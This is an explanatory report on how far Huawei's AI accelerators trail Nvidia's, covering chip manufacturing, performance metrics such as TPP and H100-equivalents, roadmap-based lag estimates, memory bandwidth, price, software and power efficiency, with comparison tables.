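# How far China trails the United States in AI chips: the lag per chip and the gap in total computing power

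## How an AI accelerator is made and how its performance is counted

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic that large AI models require, mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. The leading designers are Nvidia in the United States and Huawei, a telecoms and electronics group, in China. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced accelerators and the machines that make them. Whether to keep those restrictions depends in large part on how far behind China is.

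China trails the United States in AI chips by two measures, time and quantity. The time lag is how many years after Nvidia a Chinese maker ships a chip of the same speed. The quantity gap is the difference in the total computing power of all the chips each side produces in a year. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI computing, puts Huawei's chips three to four years behind Nvidia's, and Huawei's computing output for 2026 at under 4 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei could shorten its lag by a year and still fall further behind in output if Nvidia's suppliers expanded faster than its own.

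Both figures compare only Nvidia and Huawei. Google, AMD and Amazon also design American accelerators, and Cambricon and several others design Chinese ones. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations expects that counting them all would widen the American lead, because Huawei probably accounts for a larger share of China's output than Nvidia does of America's.

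### From the wafer to the data centre

Manufacturing starts in a foundry, a factory that makes chips that other companies design. The foundry prints many copies of a circuit onto a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into separate dies. The logic die holds the arithmetic units. The number of units that fit depends on the die's area and the foundry's process node. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and it determines how densely the foundry can pack transistors. Nodes have names such as 7 nm or 3 nm, and a smaller number means a denser node.

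A single logic die cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, and a larger die is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it. The share of dies that work is called the yield. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect density that gives a 137-square-millimetre phone chip a yield of 70 percent would give an 800-square-millimetre die a yield of 12 percent. Designers therefore put more than one die into a package. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two very large dies, and Huawei's current accelerator, the Ascend 950, has two of roughly 400 square millimetres each.

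Arithmetic units need data to work on, and ordinary memory, connected through a circuit board, supplies it too slowly. Most leading accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the logic. The logic dies and HBM stacks sit together on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with thousands of fine copper connections. Packaging joins these parts into the finished accelerator. A Blackwell package holds eight HBM stacks.

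The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes Nvidia's logic dies and provides the packaging technology, while SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply the HBM. Huawei's domestic suppliers are SMIC, China's leading foundry, for logic dies, and the memory makers CXMT and XMC for HBM, which both firms are only beginning to make in volume. Packaging is a relative strength for China, where firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of experience.

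Huawei will need that chain in the future, but so far it has relied partly on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its best accelerator of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI estimates that such foreign parts will run out during 2026, which leaves HBM as the scarcest part.

Accelerators then go into servers and racks. An H100, the Nvidia chip that most of the estimates use for comparison, typically shares a server with seven others. Blackwell chips mostly go into racks of 72, with one general-purpose processor for every two accelerators, according to the methodology of Epoch AI's sales data. Each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others in such a rack, but only 100 to chips outside it. The group of chips on the fastest network is called the scale-up domain. Huawei builds larger ones, starting with a system of 384 chips across 16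 racks. Slower links join these groups into a cluster, and training a frontier model takes a cluster of tens of thousands of accelerators.

US controls reach most of these steps. In 2020 Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued the first broad rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which covered advanced accelerators and chipmaking equipment. It set the threshold for chips at the level of Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. The Bureau revised the performance limits in a second rule a year later. The controls have covered HBM sold on its own since December 2024. Since January 2025 foundries and packaging firms have also had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre accelerator, unless an approved designer's datasheet or a low transistor count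 shows otherwise.

A large loosening came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rules are still changing. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags* on 4 December of a further interim rule and of two more bills, RASA and MATCH, on the way.

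### Operations, number formats and memory bandwidth

The basic measure of an accelerator is how many arithmetic operations it can perform per second. The usual unit is the teraflop per second (TFLOPS), or one trillion operations per second on floating-point numbers (numbers stored with a movable decimal point). A thousand TFLOPS make one PFLOPS.

The work in each operation, though, depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. FP16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Fewer bits mean less precise numbers, but also smaller circuits and less data to move, so halving the bits usually doubles the peak speed. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8. Neural networks tolerate the lower precision well. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of accelerator shipments, uses 8-bit speeds because Epoch understands that format to be widely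 used for inference, and at the major laboratories for training too.

A chip's speed is therefore almost meaningless without its number format. Huawei's Ascend 950 reaches 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4. Comparing its FP4 speed with the H100's FP8 speed would make the two chips look equal, although the Ascend is about half as fast in FP8.

Chips also differ in which number formats they support. The Ascend 910C does not natively support FP8, the H100 does, and Blackwell adds FP4.

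The other important measure is memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and logic, in gigabytes or terabytes per second. To train a model, a cluster of chips runs together for a long time, working through a vast body of data and adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training needs both fast arithmetic and high bandwidth. Inference is the running of a finished model to answer a query, and McGuire notes that bandwidth is often more important for it than arithmetic speed.

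Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once and performs many operations on each byte it fetches, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast this stage runs. In decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and rereads the model's weights for each token.

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same compute die, so they are equal if only operations are counted, but their memory bandwidth differs. The 950PR, for prefill, moves 1.6 terabytes per second, probably because it doesn't use HBM, while the 950DT moves 4. If a model's weights fill 100 gigabytes of the chip's memory, the 950PR can read them 16 times a second and the 950DT 40 times. Each reading yields one token for each user, so a user can receive at most 16 tokens a second from the 950PR and 40 from the 950DT, however many operations the chip can perform.

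### Total processing performance and H100-equivalents

Export rules need a single number that holds across formats. The one the United States uses is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the TFLOPS figure on the datasheet. The bit length is that of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. If it also has a faster mode that skips zeros in sparse data, the rule still uses the figure for dense data.

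For the H100 in FP16, this gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The FP8 result, 1,979 × 8, is almost exactly the same because the speed doubles when the number of bits halves. For the Ascend 950, the result is 1,000 × 8, or 8,000, in FP8 and the same in FP4.

A data-centre chip falls under the strictest control at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if its performance per square millimetre of die is high enough. The H100 has more than three times the TPP of the first threshold, and the Ascend 950 would also exceed that threshold if it were an American export. The case-by-case review of January 2026 applies below a TPP of 21,000, so it covers the H200 but not the B300, Nvidia's Blackwell flagship.

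TPP describes one chip. To add up millions of different chips, analysts convert them into a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS and multiplies by the number of chips:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (8-bit TFLOPS per chip ÷ 1,979)

One Ascend 950 counts as about 0.51 of an H100, the ratio of their FP8 speeds (1,000 ÷ 1,979), so a million of them count as about 505,000 H100s. The 910C lacks FP8, so Epoch AI divides its FP16 speed by the H100's instead.

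Some comparisons use the newer B300 as the yardstick. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), for example, rates the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia proposed for the Chinese market, at half the performance of a B300, which makes it half a B300-equivalent. The two units differ by a factor of more than three when TPP is the basis:

| Accelerator | Peak speed and format | TPP | Multiple of an H100 | Multiple of a B300 |
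|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 TFLOPS, FP16 | 15,800 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 TFLOPS, FP4 | 54,000 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 1,000 TFLOPS, FP8 | 8,000 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

So the same million Ascend 950s come to about half a million H100-equivalents or 148,000 B300-equivalents, and comparing a total in one unit with a total in the other would give a very wrong result.

The number format can change the result even within one unit. An 8-bit count leaves out the B300's FP4 mode, while TPP uses whichever format scores highest. Epoch AI thinks the choice of format makes no difference in most cases, but it is still worth checking when a source's ratio between Nvidia and Huawei looks unusually large or small.

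### Why peak speed overstates the work a chip does

All of these figures are calculated as if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time. In practice, the units often wait for data from memory or results from other chips in the cluster, or sit idle because software has scheduled the work badly. Utilisation is the share of peak speed achieved in real work.

Software alone can change a chip's output several times over. Epoch AI cites measurements by the research firm SemiAnalysis on one rack of Nvidia chips. With the same hardware, and therefore the same TPP, each chip produced 1,920 tokens per second with one inference program and 9,228 with another. Both programs served each user at the same speed.

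Huawei probably loses more to this than Nvidia does. Its programming software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, which frontier laboratories have used heavily and debugged for years. The best single estimate comes from researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who, McGuire reports, concluded that the Ascend 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100. Its rated TPP is about 80 percent of the H100's. If both figures are right, the 910C turns its rated speed into useful work about three-quarters as well as the H100 does. One laboratory's finding about one chip is weak evidence for a general discount, but most estimates of national output apply no discount at all, so they are likely to make Huawei look somewhat stronger than it is.

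For inference, comparing chips by arithmetic speed can instead overstate Nvidia's lead. The B300 has nearly seven times the FP4 speed of an Ascend 950DT but only twice its memory bandwidth, 8 terabytes per second against 4. Because bandwidth limits the speed of decode, Nvidia's advantage per chip at that stage may be much closer to twofold than sevenfold.

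## How many years a Chinese accelerator trails Nvidia's

The per-chip time lag can also be expressed as a performance ratio, which is how many times faster the best Nvidia chip is than the best Chinese chip on the same date.

Nvidia's rate of improvement connects the two. Suppose the best Chinese chip today matches the best that Nvidia shipped L years ago. Nvidia's newest chip is then ahead of it by exactly as much as Nvidia has improved over those L years. If Nvidia's chips become g times faster each year, the ratio R is:

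R = g^L

Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia will lead Huawei by a factor of 6.75 in 2026 and 17.5 in 2027, and it expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. These forecasts are compatible because the ratio depends on how fast chips improve as well as on the lag. With a steady four-year lag, growth of about 1.6-fold a year gives a ratio of 6.75, and growth of about twofold a year gives 17.5. Even if Huawei improves each year as fast as Nvidia did four years earlier, the ratio grows, because Nvidia now improves faster than it did then.

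Taking logarithms turns a ratio back into a lag:

L = ln R ÷ ln g

The lag implied by a ratio depends on how fast Nvidia has been improving, and that speed varies a lot. A ratio of 6.75 means a lag of four years if Nvidia improves 1.6-fold a year, but only 2.75 years if it improves 2-fold a year. By TPP, Nvidia improved 3.4-fold in the roughly three years from the H100 to the B300, which is about 1.5-fold a year. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, adds another 2.6-fold in roughly one year.

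### Two comparisons of the published roadmaps

Most estimates of the lag depend on what Nvidia and Huawei have announced. At Huawei's annual conference in September 2025, Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, gave speeds and launch dates for the company's planned chips through 2028. For the Ascend 910C, already on sale, Xu gave only the speed of a 384-chip system, 300 PFLOPS, which works out to 781 TFLOPS per chip. These speeds are in FP16 because the 910C has no FP8 mode.

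The table combines these figures with Nvidia's published specifications. The row for the Ascend 960DT, the training version of Huawei's next chip, is based on a revised plan from September 2026. An asterisk marks a chip whose date and specifications come from a roadmap.

| Accelerator | First shipped or planned | FP8 speed (PFLOPS) | TPP | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
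| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1.98 | 15,800 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 1.98 | 15,800 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | Late 2024 | 4.5 | 36,000 | 192 | 8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 4.5 | 54,000 (from FP4) | 288 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin* | Second half of 2026 | 17.5 | 140,000 | 288 | 22 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Early 2025 | 0.78 (FP16) | 12,500 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 | 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
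| Huawei Ascend 950DT* | Late 2026 | 1 | 8,000 | 144 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT* | Early 2027 | 2 | 16,000 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 970* | Late 2028 | 4 | 32,000 | Not fixed | 14.4 |

Epoch AI pairs a Huawei Ascend chip with an Nvidia chip of similar speed and counts the years between their release dates. The Ascend 950 has half the FP8 speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, so Epoch AI puts Huawei four years behind in 2026. The Ascend 970 comes close to the B200, which Nvidia shipped in late 2024. Huawei plans to release the 970 in late 2028, also four years later.

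Four years is slightly too short, because the Ascend is the slower chip in both pairs. A rough correction is to draw a smooth curve through Nvidia's launches, starting with the A100 in 2020 (TPP about 5,000), and find when the curve passed each Ascend's TPP. The lag is then about three years for the 910C, nearly five for the 950 and a little over four for the 970.

Comparing with a later Nvidia chip makes the lag look shorter. McGuire noted in December 2025 that Huawei would not beat the H200 until the Ascend 960, which it then planned to release at the end of 2027. That would be over three years after the H200. But the H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100, which came out about five years before the Ascend 960's planned release. The H200's improvement was in memory, so the shorter figure is fair only for work limited by memory.

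McGuire calculates the ratio between the total processing performance (TPP) of Nvidia's best chip and that of Huawei's, using plans that Nvidia published in March 2025 and Huawei in September 2025. Based on these plans, Nvidia's best chip is about five times faster at the end of 2025 and seventeen times faster by the second half of 2027.

The figure of seventeen is very close to Epoch AI's 17.5, but the agreement adds little confidence because both analyses rely on Nvidia's and Huawei's plans. Epoch AI divided Rubin's 35 PFLOPS in FP4 by the Ascend 950's 2 PFLOPS. Both companies have since changed their schedules. When McGuire wrote, Nvidia planned to launch Rubin Ultra, a faster follow-up to Rubin, in 2027. Epoch AI cites later reporting that the densest Rubin Ultra racks have been delayed to 2028. Huawei has moved the Ascend 960 to an earlier date.

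Epoch AI expects the lag to last mainly because of transistor density. TSMC's process for Rubin fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, while SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million. SMIC's next process, which Huawei will probably use for the 970, is only about 20 percent denser. Nvidia plans to move in 2028 to a TSMC process roughly twice as dense as SMIC's will be then.

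Huawei nonetheless plans to quadruple the speed of its chips from the 950 to the 970. Nearly all of that gain has to come from larger dies or from more dies in each package. China is good at packaging, so the plan isn't far-fetched, but each added die is another chance for the package to fail. Nvidia can enlarge its packages too. TSMC plans to increase package size from 5.5 times the area of the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

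### Why the Ascend 950 scores below the 910C

McGuire's ratio of about five and Epoch AI's 6.75 differ mainly because they use different Huawei chips. The 910C has a TPP of 12,500, and its successor, the 950, has 8,000. Dividing the B300's 54,000 by each gives 4.3 and 6.75, so McGuire must rate Nvidia's chip slightly higher to reach "about five". If "best" means highest TPP, the 910C was still China's best chip in 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make about 430,000 more of them that year.

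Part of the drop comes from the 950's smaller logic dies, which have about 40 percent less area than the 910C's, probably because smaller dies yield better at SMIC. The 950's TPP is 36 percent lower, so TPP per square millimetre hardly changed.

The other part comes from how TPP is calculated. The extra speed of the 950's FP8 and FP4 modes, which the 910C lacks, doesn't raise its TPP. A developer with an FP8 model has to run it on the 910C in a 16-bit format, at 781 TFLOPS at most. The 950 runs it at 1,000 TFLOPS, 28 percent faster, and can run a model that tolerates FP4 at 2,000. For 16-bit work, the 950 is probably slower than the 910C. If its FP16 speed is half its FP8 speed, as on the H100, it reaches only 500 TFLOPS.

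Huawei also improved features that TPP doesn't measure. According to Xu, the 950 connects to other chips at 2 terabytes per second, 2.5 times as fast as the 910C. The chip can fetch data from memory in blocks of 128 bytes instead of 512, which wastes less when the data is scattered. Compared with the 910C, the 950DT has 25 percent more memory bandwidth, but the cheaper 950PR has only half as much.

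Whether the lag grew between the two chips depends on the workload. It clearly grew for 16-bit training. For inference in FP8 or FP4, the 950 is an advance, and Nvidia's lead over it in FP8 is smaller than the headline ratio because the B300 is faster than the B200 only in FP4. In FP8, the B300 is 4.5 times as fast as the 950.

McGuire concludes instead from the drop that Huawei is struggling to make advanced chips inside China. TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and McGuire thinks it possible that few or none of the 910B and 910C chips used dies from SMIC. Nobody outside the companies knows how many dies came from each. If most came from TSMC, the 910C's lag of about three years is for a Huawei design made in Taiwan, and the 950's lag of nearly five years is the better estimate for a chip that China can make by itself.

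### Memory bandwidth and price

Huawei is closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth. The 950DT's 4 terabytes per second falls between the bandwidths of the H100 of 2022 and the H200 of 2024, so it lags by two to four years. The 960DT will have 9.6 terabytes per second, more than any Blackwell chip. Nvidia first shipped Blackwell chips with 8 terabytes per second in late 2024, so a 960DT on sale in early 2027 would surpass them a little over two years later.

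The bandwidth ratio is also smaller. It is 2 between the B300 and the 950DT, rises to 5.5 when Rubin replaces the B300, and falls to 2.3 when the 960DT replaces the 950DT. Bandwidth has historically grown more slowly than arithmetic speed, so its g in the formula is smaller and the same lag produces a smaller ratio.

Huawei's plans for memory bandwidth carry a risk that its plans for arithmetic speed do not, because they depend on Chinese HBM, which Epoch AI puts two generations behind that of the leading makers. For the 970 to reach 14.4 terabytes per second in 2028, Huawei's suppliers would have to make memory somewhere between HBM3E, which the H200 already uses, and its successor, HBM4.

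Price narrows the gap further, at least on Epoch AI's assumptions. It takes roughly $40,000 for a B300 and guesses $20,000 for a 950DT, which has no authoritative price:

| Measure | Nvidia B300 | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 speed | 13,500 TFLOPS | 2,000 TFLOPS | 6.75× |
| FP4 speed per dollar | 0.34 TFLOPS | 0.10 TFLOPS | 3.4× |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 2× |
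| Bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | None |

The tie in the last row may already be out of date. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, citing tight component supply. If the $20,000 guess was right before the increase, the chip now costs $32,000. At that price, and if the B300 still costs $40,000, the B300 delivers 5.4 times the FP4 speed per dollar and 1.6 times the bandwidth per dollar.

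Prices are a poor measure of the technology gap. Chinese companies cannot buy Blackwell chips directly, so Huawei doesn't have to compete with the B300 on price, and a shortage can raise the 950DT's price even if the chip stays the same. The price ratio mostly matters to buyers outside China who can choose between the two chips.

### Huawei's revised roadmap of September 2026

Xu originally planned to launch the Ascend 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027, and a slide from Huawei (2026) still showed that date in April 2026. In September, the company split the chip into two versions. It will launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If Huawei uses the letters as it did for the 950, the DT is for decode and training and the PR for prefill and recommendation systems.

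The 960DT's planned arithmetic speed is still what Xu announced a year earlier, 2 PFLOPS in FP8 and 4 in FP4, according to 李's (2026) report from the launch event, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！*. Its bandwidth is higher than planned. Xu had promised twice the 950's, and ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives 9.6 terabytes per second, or 2.4 times the 950's.

Huawei's 960DT has almost the same FP8 speed as Nvidia's H100, which makes the lag unusually easy to calculate. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in late 2022. Huawei would have matched it about five years later on the old schedule, and would do so a little over four years later on the new one. The change brings the lag back to roughly the four years that Epoch AI estimated before the announcement, but not below Epoch AI's range.

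Nvidia's Rubin is 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's 950 in FP4 but only 8.75 times as fast as the 960DT. Epoch AI forecast a ratio of 17.5 for 2027, but if Huawei keeps to its new dates, that ratio will not hold for most of the year. The 8.75 also illustrates the formula, since a chip equal to the H100 trails Rubin by as much as Nvidia has improved since the H100. Nvidia's TPP has risen about 8.9-fold in those four years, or 1.7-fold a year.

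The lag is steadier than the ratio, which will keep jumping up when Nvidia launches a chip and down when Huawei does. Ratios quoted six months apart can differ by a factor of two, even if neither company has changed its pace.

The 960PR could be the bigger surprise. Its FP4 speed is double what observers had expected, according to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026). If they had expected the 4 PFLOPS of the original plan, the chip would reach 8 PFLOPS. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) gives a similar figure, putting a cluster of 15,488 chips at 120 EFLOPS (an EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS), or 7.7 PFLOPS per chip. Xu's figure for a system of the same size was 60 EFLOPS in FP4.

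At 8 PFLOPS in FP4, the 960PR would have a TPP of 32,000, which Huawei had planned to reach more than a year later with the 970. It would almost match the B200 and reduce the lag to about three years, but only for work that can use FP4, such as prefill. Unless its FP8 speed has also doubled, the 960PR matches the H100 in FP8 nearly five years later.

The new dates call for caution because a finished chip is not yet a system that customers can buy. 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, reports that Huawei will sell its large 960 system in an air-cooled version from the third quarter of 2027 and a liquid-cooled one from the fourth. So most of the three-quarter gain on the chip does not reach customers who buy whole systems. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, adds that some of the numbers still need confirmation from a datasheet. However, the 950DT also seemed to be running early.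 In June, WinBuzzer (2026), in *Huawei to Debut New Ascend 950DT AI Chip in August*, expected it on Huawei's cloud service a quarter ahead of the original plan.

Huawei says it will double arithmetic speed again with the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). Doubling every year would be faster than Nvidia's average of about 1.7-fold a year since the H100, so Huawei would slowly catch up if Nvidia stayed at that average. But Nvidia's last step, from the B300 to Rubin, was 2.6-fold, and its next full generation, Feynman, is due in 2028. Huawei has also progressed more slowly than it planned, since TPP fell from the 910C to the 950.

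Huawei's longer-term idea is LogicFolding, which stacks logic dies to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei is starting with its Kirin phone chips, where it reports 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre in 2026. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip with LogicFolding in 2030, and Huawei aims to reach the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Large chips are much harder to stack. At a defect rate that would let half of two-layer phone chips work, only about 1 percent of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. Nvidia's Feynman will reportedly stack its logic in 2028, using dies from a 1.6 nm process, so LogicFolding is unlikely to shorten the lag before 2030.

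### Delivered performance and software

All the lags given so far compare peak speeds. The main evidence about performance on real work is DeepSeek's 60 percent figure for the 910C, which McGuire describes in three different ways in the same article: the 910C performs 60 percent as well as the H100, the H100 is "60 percent better" than the 910C (which would put the 910C at 62.5 percent of the H100), and the 910C performs 60 percent as well as the H200.

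The first two are nearly the same, but the third could mean something different. The 910C has 96 percent of the H100's memory bandwidth but only 67 percent of the H200's. If the researchers measured decode, which is limited by bandwidth, a score of 60 percent against an H200 would be close to the most that the 910C's memory allows, and Huawei's software would be good. The same score against an H100 would mean that over a third of the 910C's bandwidth is wasted. McGuire doesn't say what workload the researchers measured, so the figure isn't enough to judge the software.

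If the H100 version is right and arithmetic speed limited the work, the 910C's lower utilisation takes away a quarter of its speed. Under the formula, this loss adds about 0.6 years to the lag if Nvidia improves 1.6-fold a year, or 0.4 years if it improves twofold. A four-year lag on paper would then be about four and a half years in practice. This assumes that the 950 and 960 lose as much speed as the 910C, but they may not, because Huawei changed the design.

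Some of that change was meant to help programmers. Earlier Ascend chips used only SIMD, in which one instruction acts on a long row of numbers. SIMD uses silicon efficiently but is hard to program. The 950 adds SIMT, in which many small threads run the same program on separate pieces of data. Nvidia's CUDA uses SIMT, so CUDA programs should be easier to move to the new chips.

Huawei's CANN software has existed since 2018, but Epoch AI still considers it years behind Nvidia's CUDA, which benefits from its users' work. Frontier laboratories find where the software wastes time, for example in the small programs that run on the arithmetic units or in how a model is split across chips. Nvidia fixes the software and uses what it has learned in its next design. Huawei has had fewer such users, and attempts to train large models on its Ascend chips have gone badly.

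Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could give Huawei the same kind of help. They are short of chips, so they have a strong reason to get more out of each one, and export controls push more of their work onto Huawei's Ascend chips. Many of them also publish their models and methods, so Huawei can learn from them more easily than Nvidia can from a secretive American laboratory.

Huawei has been trying to attract outside developers. Xu promised to open-source most of CANN by the end of 2025 and to open the interfaces of the rest, including the compiler. Huawei also committed 30,000 development boards and 1,500 PFLOPS of computing power a year to these developers, equivalent to about 1,900 of its 910C chips. 财经网 reports from Huawei's conference that by September 2026 outsiders made up 61 percent of CANN's developers, and its community had more than 5,200 active members a month.

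These numbers show interest but don't measure speed. The laboratories' use of their own chips is better evidence. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models, but China's leading laboratories still train largely on Nvidia chips. Huawei can therefore expect plenty of help with inference software soon. Help with training software, where CANN probably needs it most, will come more slowly.

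Better software would close only a small part of the lag. If Huawei's CANN became as efficient as Nvidia's CUDA, Huawei would recover the half-year or so it loses to poor utilisation, but its chips would still be four years behind.

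## Performance per watt and the use of larger clusters

When each chip is slow, a data centre can use more of them. Huawei relies heavily on this approach, and its most visible cost is electricity. Performance per watt is the number of operations per second that a chip or system performs for each watt it draws:

performance per watt = operations per second ÷ power in watts

A chip can lag by different amounts in speed and efficiency, because it can gain speed by drawing more power. Nvidia's rated power per chip rose from 400 watts for the A100 to 1,000 watts for the B200, so part of its gain in speed per chip came from higher power use rather than better efficiency.

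### What determines a chip's efficiency

Logic dies use most of their power to switch transistors and charge the wires between them. A standard approximation for this power is:

P = C × V² × f

C is the capacitance that the chip charges and discharges, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. A newer process node lowers C, because the transistors are smaller and the wires shorter, and often allows a lower V as well. Huawei gets little of this gain while SMIC remains on 5–7 nm-class processes. Larger packages account for most of Huawei's planned increase in speed, but they don't improve performance per watt, because a second identical die doubles a chip's power as well as its speed.

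A higher clock frequency usually needs a higher voltage, and power rises with the square of the voltage. If a designer lowers both by 10 percent, the chip loses 10 percent of its speed but 27 percent of its power, and its performance per watt rises by 23 percent. The designer can then make up for the lost speed by using about 11 percent more silicon. Nvidia can get extra silicon more easily than Huawei can, so a shortage of dies can also worsen Huawei's lag in efficiency.

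Moving data also takes energy, and more over longer distances. According to Epoch AI, Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip, in which some signals take a short vertical path instead of a long horizontal one, uses 41 percent less power. Distance matters between chips as well. Copper cables can carry data within a rack with little energy, but links across a room need optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back and draw power constantly. A system that spreads its work over many weak chips needs more of these links.

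### The efficiency of single chips

Huawei's Atlas 350, a plug-in card that went on sale in March 2026, allows a chip-level comparison. It uses the slower of two versions of the Ascend 950PR. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on Ascend hardware, lists the card at under 600 watts, and TrendForce, a market research firm, lists it at 600. The table compares it with Nvidia's chips at their maximum rated power.

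| Chip | First shipped | 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | Rated power (W) | TFLOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 700 | 1.41 |
| Nvidia B200 | Late 2024 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.25 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR (Atlas 350) | Early 2026 | 425 | 600 | 0.71 |

The B200 is 5.3 times as fast as Huawei's card but only 3.2 times as efficient, because it draws more power. Measured in years, however, Huawei lags further in efficiency than in speed. Its card is slightly less efficient than the A100, which came out nearly six years earlier, while the 950 trails by nearly five years in total processing performance. Nvidia's efficiency has improved only about 1.3-fold a year since the A100, so even a modest efficiency gap represents many years of progress.

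The efficiency lag also depends on the number format. In FP4, the card reaches 2.6 TFLOPS per watt, close to the H100's 2.8 in FP8. For a model that tolerates FP4, the lag is therefore between three and four years.

### CloudMatrix 384 and whole-system power

Besides its AI chips, a data centre has to power general-purpose processors, memory, network switches and cooling. The best-known test of Huawei's approach is the CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascend 910Cs. Twelve of its 16 racks hold 32 910Cs each, and the other four hold switches. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Each 910C is about a third as fast as a Blackwell chip, but Huawei's system has more than five times as many chips, so it reaches 300 PFLOPS in 16-bit work, against about 180 for Nvidia's rack. It also has 2.1 times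 the memory bandwidth and 3.6 times the memory.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts the total power at 559 kilowatts for Huawei's system and 145 for Nvidia's. The efficiency gap follows in three steps:

- Speed: 300 ÷ 180 = 1.67 times Nvidia's
- Power: 559 ÷ 145 = 3.86 times Nvidia's
- Power per operation: 3.86 ÷ 1.67 = 2.3 times Nvidia's

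Patel and colleagues give slightly higher ratios in their text, 4.1 for power and 2.5 for power per operation. The gap in power per unit of memory bandwidth is smaller, at 1.8 to 1.9 times, so the system looks better for decode than for training.

Some of the extra power goes to the network. The CloudMatrix has 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 for each accelerator, while Nvidia links the chips in its rack with copper. In 2022 Nvidia announced a system that linked 256 H100s with optics but never put it into production. Patel and colleagues blame the system's cost, power use and unreliability.

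Huawei's product pages allow the same calculation for the newer Ascend 950DT. Huawei rates an Atlas 950 cabinet, which holds 64 of the chips, at about 100 kilowatts, and the Atlas 650E, an air-cooled server with eight, at a maximum of 14.5 kilowatts.

| System | Chips | 16-bit speed (PFLOPS) | Power (kW) | Power per chip (kW) | TFLOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 180 | 145 | 2.0 | 1.24 |
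| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 300 | 559 | 1.5 | 0.54 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 cabinet | 64 | 31.1 | 100 | 1.6 | 0.31 |
| Huawei Atlas 650E server | 8 | 3.4 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 0.23 |

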